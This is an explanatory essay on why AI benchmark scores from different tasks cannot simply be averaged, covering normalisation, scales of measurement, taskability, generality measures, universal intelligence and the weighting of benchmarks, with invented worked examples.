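# Measuring taskability and general capability across domains that share no common baseline

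## Why scores from different tasks cannot simply be added up

Measuring an AI system's general capability means putting a number on how well it does across many different kinds of task. The problem arises with general-purpose systems such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, because the same system can follow instructions in ordinary language to write a program, sit a chemistry exam or play a computer game. Researchers want to measure both its capability, meaning how difficult a task it can carry out, and its taskability, meaning how readily it accepts a new task and turns the instructions into the right actions.

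Each of these tasks has its own scoring method, and they share no common baseline. *How Do You Measure AI?*, in Communications of the ACM, compares the evaluator to someone looking at a group of Olympic gold medallists without knowing what sport they play.

### Benchmarks and raw scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where surveyors cut a horizontal groove into a surface to support a levelling rod and measured elevations from that mark. In AI, a benchmark combines a test dataset with a metric, the rule that turns a system's outputs into a number. The dataset pairs inputs with the desired outputs, and developers are supposed to keep it out of training. These numbers can affect regulation, since the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help decide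 which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

Researchers can use an AI benchmark to compare two systems on the same tasks, but not to compare a result on that benchmark with a result on another. Different benchmarks have no common reference point like the surveyor's mark from which many heights are measured.

A raw score, the result in a task's own units, whether points, per cent correct or seconds, means almost nothing on its own. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) showed this with games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. It compared several learning programs on 55 games with random play and, on some games, a human beginner. The best learning program scored 44 at Boxing, where random play scored −1 and the beginner −2. At H.E.R.O., a score of 44 would have been very poor, since random play scored 712 and the beginner 6,087.

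A reader can't tell whether a raw score of 44 is good or bad without two reference results from the same task. The lower reference is the result that counts as 0, such as the score from random guessing. The upper reference is the result that counts as 1, such as the score of a practised human.

Percentages aren't much safer to add up than other scores, even though they all run from 0 to 100. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) puts the average of human experts at about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, so a score there that might look mediocre is at expert level. The percentage also depends on which questions the designers picked. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that designers often calibrate benchmarks against what earlier AI systems could do rather than against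 people. A low percentage on a new benchmark may therefore show little more than that its designers wanted questions the last generation of systems got wrong.

A raw score depends on the system, the task and how the test is run, so a model can have more than one score on a single benchmark. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the test software preserved its reasoning between requests. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly at these puzzles even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the shortfall to the test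 set-up.

### Order, distance and multiples

Even with the references in place, we still need to know which arithmetic is valid for the scores. The standard vocabulary for this comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who wrote after a British committee had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured and failed to agree. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) classified scales by how their numbers can be transformed and still serve their purpose.

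Places in a race form an ordinal scale. The runner in first place beat the runner in second, but the places are the same whether the gap was a hundredth of a second or a minute. Any other labels that kept the order would give the same information.

Celsius is an interval scale, on which differences mean something too. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Averages also remain equivalent when the scale changes. The mean of 10 and 20 degrees Celsius is 15, and the mean of the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, 50 and 68, is 59, which equals 15 degrees Celsius. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention.

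The Kelvin scale starts from a true zero, so it is a ratio scale, on which multiples are meaningful. The same two temperatures are about 283 and 293 kelvin, so the warmer is about 3.5% higher. Lengths, weights and durations are also measured on ratio scales, which can be converted only by changing the unit, as from feet to inches.

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, applies the scheme to AI. Training time and energy use are measured on ratio scales, and leaderboard rank is ordinal. The paper gives only a hypothetical example of an interval scale, an ability score from item response theory, which is a statistical method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together.

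Per cent correct is a ratio scale when it is used to count right answers, since 80 right answers are twice as many as 40. It is a much weaker scale for measuring capability, because the step from 90 to 95% might take far more ability than the step from 50 to 55%, or less, and we cannot tell which from the exam. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a 1959 classification in which Stevens listed raw scores among the ordinal scales.

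The scale used for scores can change which system has the higher average. Suppose one system scores 50 and 50 on two tests, and another scores 90 and 5. The first has the higher average, 50 against 47.5. Squaring every score keeps the order on each test the same, but the averages become 2,500 and 4,062.5, which puts the second system ahead. The order of the results therefore gives no reason to prefer the plain percentages to their squares, and anyone who does needs another reason. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) makes the general point that the choice of scale is arbitrary when researchers infer a hidden quality from test results.

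Statisticians have never fully accepted Stevens's scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that its users ignore both the old criticisms and decades of newer data analysis. Stevens himself was less strict than some of his followers. He granted that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results and saw no good purpose in outlawing it, but he held that such an average is in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Nobody knows how unequal the steps are on AI benchmarks, but people average the scores anyway. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) finds that nearly all benchmark rankings rely on the arithmetic mean, and *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) likewise describes average accuracy across tasks as a common way to summarize a benchmark.

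### What an absolute baseline would have to be

An absolute baseline would give every task the same zero and the same unit. A score of zero on a chemistry exam would mean the same lack of capability as a score of zero in a computer game, and a gain of one unit in either would be the same amount of progress. An evaluator could then add scores from different tasks.

People can create such a scale by agreeing on a unit. Romero and colleagues note that the metre began as an agreed fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and that horsepower, James Watt's unit, puts a mill and a light bulb on one scale. But the measurements must also fit the scale. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which measures difficulty with language models as reference machines, describes one way to check this. If the result is a ratio scale, swapping one reference machine for another should change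 only the unit, as converting kelvin to rankine does (both start at absolute zero, but rankine uses Fahrenheit-sized degrees). If the swap also adds an offset, as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does, the zero was arbitrary.

AI has no common baseline in general use. In *Measuring the Complexity of Domains Used to Evaluate AI Systems*, Pereyda and Holder (2021) complained that the field had no objective way to compare the complexity of test domains, and tried to build one. They trained neural networks of many sizes on four sets of images and a pole-balancing game, then calculated each domain's complexity from how performance varied with network size. The ranking matched their expectations. However, their figures are shares that add up to 1 across the five domains, so adding a sixth would change the unit. Perrier questions whether systems can be ranked in a single order at all, since one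 system may excel at some tasks and lag at others. If they can't, a better unit wouldn't help.

Most evaluators settle for something more modest, a separate zero and full mark for each task. The normalised score is the result:

normalised score = (raw score − lower reference) ÷ (upper reference − lower reference)

The same formula is standard among people who build statistical indices of countries. *Step 4 Normalisation* (Domínguez-Torreiro, 2023), a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), calls the two references goalposts. For example, if the references are the freezing and boiling points of water (32 and 212 degrees Fahrenheit), the formula converts a Fahrenheit reading to the Celsius reading divided by 100, so 68 degrees Fahrenheit becomes 0.2.

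Ideally, according to Bellemare and colleagues, equal normalised scores should mean equally good play in two different games. The formula can't guarantee that, because it only shifts the zero and resizes the unit, and the rest depends on the reference scores chosen. In Boxing, with random play (−1) as the lower reference and the beginner (−2) as the upper one, the best learning program's score of 44 becomes −45, because the beginner did worse than chance.

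### Three systems and three tasks

In a fictional example of the problem with raw scores, three systems (X, Y and Z) each take a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, attempt a set of open-answer mathematics problems, and play a computer game.

| Task and unit | Chance or random play | Practised human | Maximum or record | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-option exam, per cent correct | 25 | 85 | 100 (maximum) | 85 | 70 | 55 |
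| Open-answer mathematics, per cent solved | 0 | 10 | 100 (maximum) | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| Game, points | 200 | 7,200 | 140,200 (record) | 14,200 | 3,700 | 7,200 |

The plain average of the three raw scores is 4,763 for X, 2,422 for Z and 1,265 for Y. This is the same order as the game scores, because the other two tasks barely affect the average. If Y had full marks on both the exam and the mathematics, its average would rise only to 1,300, still far behind Z. X would still come first, with 4,733, if it scored zero on both.

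The game counts for so much because its designers happened to use large numbers. Had they awarded one point where they awarded a thousand, it would have counted for far less. Real evaluations have the same problem, and a first attempt at rescaling may not fix it. When Bellemare and colleagues averaged scores already normalised against simple baseline programs, one learning method looked dramatically better than the other four, entirely because of its result in a single game, Zaxxon.

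Leaving the game out doesn't fix the average, because the exam and mathematics scores aren't comparable even though both are percentages. Blind guessing gets 25 on the exam, while 25 in mathematics, Y's score, is 2.5 times the practised human's result. Domínguez-Torreiro warns that a shared unit doesn't make two scales comparable, giving the example of national income per head and research funding per head, which are both in euros but have very different spreads. The JRC's *Normalisation* (2019), an earlier set of slides, summarises the advice as "avoid adding up apples and oranges". Scales can also differ in direction, since a high score is good in an exam but a high time is bad in a race.

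### The decisions an evaluator faces

Economists have long combined measurements in different units into a single index. The United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, for example, combines patents per head, years of schooling and the spread of telephones into one figure per country. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) uses that index as its worked example and describes ten steps for building one. They include developing a theory of what the index should measure, choosing, normalising and weighting the data, and testing how far the ranking depends on those choices. The handbook also acknowledges that building an index depends more on the modeller's craftsmanship than on universally accepted scientific rules.

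Somebody who wants an overall score for AI systems faces a similar run of decisions:

1. What the score should measure: how readily a system takes on new tasks, how difficult a task it can carry out, or how evenly its success spreads over different kinds of task.
2. Which tasks to include, and how much each one counts.
3. Which results to count as 0 and as 1 on each task.
4. What to use as the upper reference when nobody knows the best possible result, a problem that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, stated for an open-ended game world.
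5. How to combine the normalised scores into one figure.
6. Whether to do without a shared score altogether, and rank systems by comparing them with one another.
7. Whether to treat results on many benchmarks as signs of one hidden ability, and estimate that.
8. Whether the time a task takes a human can serve as the common unit.
9. Whether to give up the single score and describe what each task demands.
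10. How to check the result against work that played no part in building it.

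## Deciding what to measure: taskability, capability or generality

Before choosing any tasks, an evaluator has to decide what the score should measure. Capability and taskability can be entirely separate in machines, so a system may be very good at one hard job but unable to pick up another from an explanation. People often treat the two as the same thing because a person who is very good at one hard job can usually pick up another if someone explains it.

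IBM's Watson beat human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* after a team of experts had put a person-century of work into tailoring its learning and reasoning to the quiz by hand (Laird, Gluck and colleagues, *Interactive Task Learning*, 2017). Watson was very capable at that one task, but nobody could give it a different one just by asking. By contrast, people taught Rosie, a robotic agent described in the same article, 17 games and puzzles, such as tic-tac-toe and the Tower of Hanoi, by talking to it. These games are simple, but Rosie's programmers didn't have to write a new program for each one.

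### Taskability and interactive task learning

This use of "taskability" goes back to two 2014 grants from the US National Science Foundation to the University of Michigan. The larger, worth $298,619, ran until March 2017. Its abstract, on the grants database Grantome, defines taskability as an agent's ability to accept high-level instructions from a human and turn them into a suitable plan of sensing, reasoning or action.

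At the time, people directed agents with either low-level commands that matched the machine's design or an engineered command language that was shorthand for them. A robot's owner might have to tell it to move its arm to a certain point and close its gripper. A taskable robot would accept "put the toys away", work out the steps itself, and ask about anything it didn't understand.

The Michigan researchers wrote that little or no research on the subject existed, although earlier programs had addressed parts of the problem. Instructo-Soar had learned simple block-moving tasks from instructions in a simulated world. Understand, a still earlier program, had tried to extract the goal and legal moves of the Tower of Hanoi from written descriptions, but its developers simulated much of the translation by hand and never applied the program to other problems.

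The second grant, for $13,510, paid for a workshop in Ann Arbor on 12 and 13 May 2014. According to the project report on Grantome, the eleven attendees agreed to replace the term "taskability" with "interactive task learning", a process in which an agent learns what a task is by interacting with a teacher. Taskability is more useful for measurement because it is a property that a system can have more or less of. It also covers a system that follows an instruction perfectly but remembers nothing about it the next day.

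Laird and colleagues, who included all the workshop's attendees, later set out eight requirements for such an agent. Three concern learning. The agent should learn many types of task, extract the right knowledge from what the teacher tells it, and learn from very little data without long pauses. Two concern performance. The agent should perform tasks well, and eventually about as efficiently as if someone had programmed them by hand. The other three concern interaction. Agent and teacher should understand each other even when the instructions contain mistakes, an untrained person should be able to teach the agent, and teaching it should take little more effort than teaching a human. Some uses add requirements, such as safeguards against malicious teaching.

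They didn't turn these requirements into a score, and listed the choice of metrics among the open challenges. But the requirements suggest four things to count: the range of tasks a system accepts, the amount of instruction it needs, the number of corrections it needs, and how often it succeeds after instruction. Suppose two assistants, M and N, each receive the same 100 requests:

| | M | N |
|---|---|---|
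| Requests accepted | 90 | 50 |
| Finished without correction | 45 | 40 |
| Finished in total, including after correction | 72 | 45 |
| Average length of instructions, in words | 60 | 20 |

N finished 90% of the tasks it accepted, compared with 80% for M, but M finished 72% of all requests, compared with 45% for N. N also needed far less explanation and correction. A single taskability score therefore has the same problem as an average over different benchmarks, because someone has to decide how many extra words of instruction one more finished task is worth.

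The test environment matters too. Laird and colleagues compare an agent that plays chess on a physical board with one that plays in a simulator. The first has to know how the pieces move, when it may castle and when the game is over. The simulator lists the legal moves, so an agent can play legal chess by picking moves at random, without having learned the rules. Many Atari games have a similar weakness as tests of taskability. Their instructions amount to moving an object around, scoring points and staying alive, so a high score is almost no evidence that the system could have understood a more complicated request.

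Laird and colleagues also doubted that deep learning would be the core method, because it needed so much data and their agent would have to learn from a single explanation. That doubt now looks wrong, since the language models that accept tasks in plain English are deep-learning systems. They still need a lot of data, but they are trained on it before a user gives them a task.

### Separating capability from generality

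Capability and generality are easier to define mathematically, if we can rank tasks by difficulty. In 2021 a team of researchers proposed two measures for humans, other animals and machines. They wanted to measure how general an individual is, which older statistics couldn't do. Psychologists use the *g* factor, for example, to summarise the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others, but it describes a population rather than any one member.

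Similar scores across different tests don't reliably show that a system is general. The team gave an example in which two agents both average 0.625 over six tasks. The first has much more even scores, with a variance of 0.016 against 0.203, so it looks more general. But each task consists of four questions, and sorting the questions by difficulty makes the second agent look more general. It is good at the easy questions and fails the hard ones, while the first fails some questions at every level of difficulty because it gets every question in one subject wrong. The grouping into tasks had hidden this. Comparing the variances also requires 0.75 on one task to mean the same as 0.75 on another, which we can't assume.

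The team's method starts by plotting an agent's success rate, ψ(*h*), against difficulty, *h*. Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

If an agent solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond, its capability is 5. To measure generality, we also need the average difficulty of the agent's successes, *H*:

*H* = (1 ÷ Ψ) × ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h*

For the agent that solves everything up to 5, the successes have an average difficulty of 2.5, which is half its capability. An agent with the same capability that misses some easy tasks and solves some harder ones has a higher *H*. The spread, *S*, measures how far an agent departs from the clean cut-off, and generality is its reciprocal:

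*S* = √(Ψ × (2*H* − Ψ))

generality = 1 ÷ *S*

An agent with a perfectly clean cut-off has a spread of zero and infinite generality. The team therefore also used a normalised version that runs from −1 to 1. If difficulties run from 0 to *q*, this version equals 1 − *S*² ÷ (Ψ × (*q* − Ψ)). It is 0 for an agent whose success rate is the same at every difficulty, and negative for one that does better on hard tasks than on easy ones.

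Here is an invented example with two systems, P and Q, and equal numbers of tasks in four bands of difficulty:

| Difficulty | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| Q | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both systems have a capability of 2, because the areas are equal. P's successes have an average difficulty of 1.1, which gives a spread of √0.4, or about 0.63, and a generality of about 1.58. Q's successes have an average difficulty of 2, which gives a spread of 2 and a generality of 0.5. On the normalised scale, P gets 0.9 and Q gets 0. If P's results were reversed, rising from 0% on the easiest tasks to 100% on the hardest, its average would still be 50%, but its normalised generality would be −0.9.

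People who rely on P can predict fairly well from a task's difficulty whether P will manage it, but difficulty doesn't help them predict whether Q will. Q might be a specialist that correctly answers every question in history and law and none in physics and chemistry, or it might get a random half of all its answers right. Both would produce the same curve, so we'd have to sort the results by subject to tell which it is.

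### What the generality measure found

When the team gave 23 mazes to 496 people, the average normalised generality was only 0.31, and about 13% of people scored below zero. The correlation between capability and generality was 0.03, so a person's capability at the mazes was almost no help in predicting their generality.

On a test of continuing or completing series of letters, 48 people averaged 0.45. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions in the letters did very well on capability but were less general than most of the people. They could solve some difficult series with this kind of pattern but failed simple series with another kind. But on a different test, derived from reinforcement learning (learning from reward), the machines were more general than the humans.

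In an object-recognition task, humans were the most capable and the most general of eight groups; the others were macaques and six neural networks. I would not read much into the correlation of 0.92 between capability and generality, because the task covered a narrow range of difficulty and the results were group averages. Rats that had to recognise a new smell among up to 72 scored close to zero on generality. The number of smells a rat had to remember poorly predicted whether it would succeed.

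Psychologists have long debated whether general ability matters less among the most able people, an idea known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns. In terms of these measures, the law predicts that generality falls as capability rises. The team found a relevant fall in only one of its scenarios, a classic exercise in sorting iris flowers into three species.

The iris results also show a weakness of the method, which is that its rankings depend on how difficulty is defined. The team measured 419 classification programs twice, using different definitions of how hard a flower is to classify. The first definition counted how many of the ten most similar flowers belonged to another species. On that scale, a neural network was the most capable program and a type of decision tree was the most general. The second definition used the number of conditions a decision tree needs to reach an answer,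 and two other programs ranked first for capability and generality.

Capability is measured in units of difficulty, so comparing it across domains requires a scale on which a maze and a letter series can be equally difficult. We therefore still need a common baseline, but for difficulties instead of scores. That is some progress, since we can sometimes work out a task's difficulty from the task itself, by counting the smells to remember, for example, without testing anyone. Other researchers rate each task on several demands and give each system a profile of abilities instead.

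### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to using skill as a measure of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have been good at learning, but a chess program may owe its skill to knowledge its developers built in or to an enormous number of practice games. Developers can raise a program's skill as much as they like in these ways, so its skill at chess shows little about how it would cope with anything else.

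Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ *p*(*C*) × *GD* ÷ (*P* + *E*)]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value we place on reaching it. *C* is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and *p*(*C*) is the probability of that course. *P* stands for priors, the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and *E* for experience, the relevant new information it receives in training. *GD* is generalisation difficulty, meaning how much of the solution the system can't get from its starting knowledge and the simplest program that fits the training examples.

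Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with a small example. A program is given two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are true. If the next point, −0.1, is also true, that rule fails. A program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have labelled −0.1 correctly, although it is a longer program.

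Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. If priors and experience add up to 0.3 for one and 0.9 for the other, the last part of the formula gives 2 for the first and about 0.67 for the second, so the first gets three times the credit. Difficulty, priors and experience are all measured as fractions of the length of a solution program, not in points or seconds, so this part of the formula avoids the problem of different scoring scales.

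The skill level θ is still in the task's own units, and Chollet relies on ω to convert them to a common scale. If a game's designers multiplied all the points by 1,000, we would divide ω by 1,000 and the weighted skill would stay the same. But someone also has to decide what solving the game is worth compared with passing a chemistry exam. Chollet calls this value subjective and stipulates that we choose it to make skills comparable. The main objection to using his definition as an overall score is that it takes as an input the comparison the evaluator was trying to make.

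The formula is also difficult to use in practice, because it depends on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, which no general procedure can find. Chollet's own benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), avoids this calculation. Its puzzles assume only knowledge that he thinks humans are born with, about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, so that test-takers start with roughly the same knowledge. The ARC-AGI-3 games are a later version of this idea.

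Efficiency in Chollet's sense is also different from taskability. A language model that learned thousands of tasks in training may need only one sentence of instruction, which makes it very taskable, but Chollet would count that earlier knowledge against it. Someone who wants an assistant to sort their invoices has no reason to penalize it for what it already knows, and Chollet himself accepts that skill is the right measure when the only aim is to do a specified task.

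### How researchers measure taskability now

There is still no standard taskability score, so an evaluator has to assemble one from tests of narrower properties. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) sorts the existing tests of agents under five headings, including autonomy and goal-directed behaviour, but none of the five is taskability.

The most direct tests give a system a task in plain language and check whether it succeeds. In one kind of navigation test, an agent in an unfamiliar building receives directions such as "go up the stairs, turn right and stop next to the bed". A common navigation score gives 0 for failure and, for success, the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's route, capped at 1. An agent that walks 20 metres to its goal when the shortest route is 10 metres gets 0.5.

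Other tests check whether an agent chooses the right software tools for a request. MultiCAT-Bench counts a response as correct if the agent picks exactly the right tools and settings, or uses no tool when the request doesn't need one. The Tool Dexterity Index gives 1 point for the best use of a tool, subtracts 1 for misuse and half a point for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent with seven good choices, two misuses and one missed tool would score 0.45. Both measures cover one step between the instruction and the finished task, so an agent could do well on them and still misunderstand what the user wanted.

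Success on one wording of a task isn't enough either, because users phrase the same request differently. An evaluator can test for this by rewriting each instruction several times without changing its meaning. A system that succeeds on 70% of tasks with each of three wordings could succeed under all three on as many as 70% of tasks, if it fails the same ones each time, or as few as 10%, if it fails different ones each time. The average is 70% in both cases, so the evaluator should also report the share of tasks on which the system succeeds under every wording.

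Unpredictable behaviour affects users as well as scores. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some people hesitated to give an agent instructions because they didn't know how far it would go in acting on them. The researchers called this "prompt gambling". A test that supplies all the instructions would miss the tasks that such people are too wary to give the agent.

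A third approach is to measure how much real work needs a human to steer it. Google DeepMind found in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. AI wrote most of the company's production code at the time. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise concludes that some components of AI research are becoming automated but humans remain involved.

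The 88% is useful because it comes from real work, but it isn't a clean measure of taskability. It counts both people who corrected a misunderstanding and people who wrote part of the code. It also depends on which jobs the engineers hand over. If a better model leads them to hand over harder ones, the share that needs steering could stay the same or rise even though the model is easier to task. To compare two models this way, an evaluator would have to give them the same mix of work.

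How a task is defined matters just as much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is a high level of capability, but people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so a human has done part of the work before the system receives a well-defined task.

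Most benchmarks hide this kind of work, because their designers write the instructions carefully and give every system the same ones. The set-up can also hide capability, as it did when GPT-5.6 Sol played the ARC-AGI-3 games. To measure capability, an evaluator should therefore look for the instructions and settings with which each system performs best. To measure taskability, they should use instructions as ordinary users write them, including the mistakes.

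## Choosing the tasks and how much each one counts

An evaluator who wants one number for capability has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts. These are the same decision, because leaving a task out gives it a weight of zero. The most extreme way to avoid the decision is to include every possible task and derive the weights mathematically.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, attempted exactly this. They took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned that into a formula:

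Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the system being tested, and Υ(π) is its score. Each μ is an environment, which is a task written as a program. The agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best agent always guesses one.

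*V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. No environment may give more than 1 in total, so a very long game can't outweigh the rest. The sum includes every environment that a computer could simulate and that stays within this limit.

*K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

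There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58. Legg and Hutter wanted a test that rewards this preference for simplicity on average.

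Under this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue scores lower than a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. The basic program can pick up simple patterns in many environments, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

### Why the formula doesn't settle the weights

Like Chollet's formula, this one depends on the length of the shortest program, so nobody can calculate the score exactly.

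A deeper difficulty is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. If a language has a built-in command for chess, the chess program is very short and chess gets a large weight. The formula therefore needs a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs all the programs. Switching to another machine changes complexities by no more than a fixed number of bits, which is harmless for many purposes, but a difference of 10 bits multiplies or divides a weight by 1,024.

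Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* gives an extreme example, a machine that runs one chosen environment when it receives the program "1" and requires a long string of zeros before it will run anything else. The chosen environment then has a weight of one half, and all the others combined have almost none. An evaluator could follow the formula and still make nearly the whole score depend on chess.

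Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved an even more damaging result in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any strategy a computer could follow, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which that strategy gets almost the highest possible score. The machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent sticks to the strategy, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

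These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. If we required a natural machine to be easy to simulate on some trusted machine, we would still have to choose the trusted machine.

Researchers also dispute whether simple tasks should carry more weight. Hibbard argues that Occam's razor favours short answers, whereas the programs in this formula are questions, and longer programs pose harder questions that should arguably count for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

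### When every possible task counts equally

Giving all possible tasks equal weight makes every system tie, even though it looks fairer than unequal weights. This is the no-free-lunch result. Suppose a lamp is on or off each day, and a system has to predict the fourth day from the first three. There are 16 possible four-day records. Every three-day record appears in two of them, once with the lamp on the next day and once with it off, so any rule is right in exactly 8 of the 16.

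Researchers often choose between learning methods by testing them on held-out data and picking the one that performs best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, shows that if all problems count equally, picking the one that performs worst does just as well on average.

Wolpert, who proved the first of these theorems, uses equal weights as a tool for proofs and doesn't recommend them. He concludes that, in practice, a method does well when it fits the problems people actually give it. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids the tie because its weights are unequal, and *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that a preference for simplicity is enough to let some methods beat others. But anyone who replaces equal weights with unequal ones must justify the choice, as *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) points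 out, and so must anyone who chooses equal weights.

A score can therefore distinguish between systems only if it ignores or discounts a great many possible tasks. An equally weighted average of ten benchmarks can do so because choosing those ten excludes nearly all other tasks.

### A version that runs on a real computer

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the theory into a working test. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and used each program as an environment. Each extra bit of length halves the chance of generating a given program, so a plain average over the sample already favours short programs. They discarded programs that ran for too long and ran each of the others twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero.

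They tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 programs. In trials of 100,000 steps, the agents finished in the expected order. From worst to best, they were a random agent, one that only tracked the average reward of each action, three increasingly sophisticated learning programs, and MC-AIXI, which builds a model of its environment and plans ahead. But MC-AIXI learned slowly and no longer came first in shorter trials, so the choice of trial length can also change the ranking.

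The results held up when Legg and Veness made small changes to the reference machine, but they tried only one basic design. I would treat the expected order as a sanity check. It doesn't show whether we can trust the test on two systems whose order we don't already know.

They also suggested that a more elaborate reference machine should resemble the real world, so that each challenge would come up as often in the test as it does in life. Many practical evaluators want something close to this, but it requires basing the weights on facts about the world instead of on the theory of computation.

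### Equal weight for each benchmark

In practice evaluators start from a short list of benchmarks, and the simplest rule is to count each one equally. Nobody then has to argue that law matters more than medicine. The cost is that the weights depend on which benchmarks happen to exist. Here is an invented example with two systems, A and B, whose scores we can assume are already comparable:

| | A | B |
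|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80 | 60 |
| Law | 50 | 60 |
| Medicine | 50 | 66 |
| Average of the three | 60 | 62 |
| Average after adding a second coding benchmark with the same scores | 65 | 61.5 |

B leads on the first average and A on the second, although neither system has changed and the extra benchmark adds no new information. Coding is easy to score automatically, so a real list might well contain several coding benchmarks and only one for law.

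One remedy is to group similar benchmarks and count each group once. This puts B back in front, as long as law and medicine remain separate groups. If the evaluator combines them as "professional knowledge", coding again makes up half the score, and A leads by 65 to 61.5. Nash averaging, which chooses the weights automatically, prevents exact duplicates from changing the result.

Task lists often contain many near-duplicates. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, looked for lists that EU regulators could use to count the distinct tasks an AI system can do. O*NET, a database of American occupations, has about 19,500 task statements, with "recommending" economic policies listed separately from "advising" on them. It also sorts work into about 300 broader activities. Weighting every task statement equally would give more total weight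 to the jobs the database describes in most detail.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, likewise warn that a plain average changes arbitrarily with the sample of tasks. They want evaluators to use a diverse and representative sample, but that requires specifying the population of tasks the sample should represent.

### Equal weight for each ability

Psychologists have spent more than a century sorting human mental abilities into groups, which an evaluator could borrow. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) did this to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification built from statistical analysis of many ability tests. They made each domain worth 10 points to prioritise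 breadth, and a total of 100 points means AGI.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
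| Total | 27 | 57 |

A fashionable subject can't gain weight just because people keep writing tests for it, as it could in a list of benchmarks. The profile shows that both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

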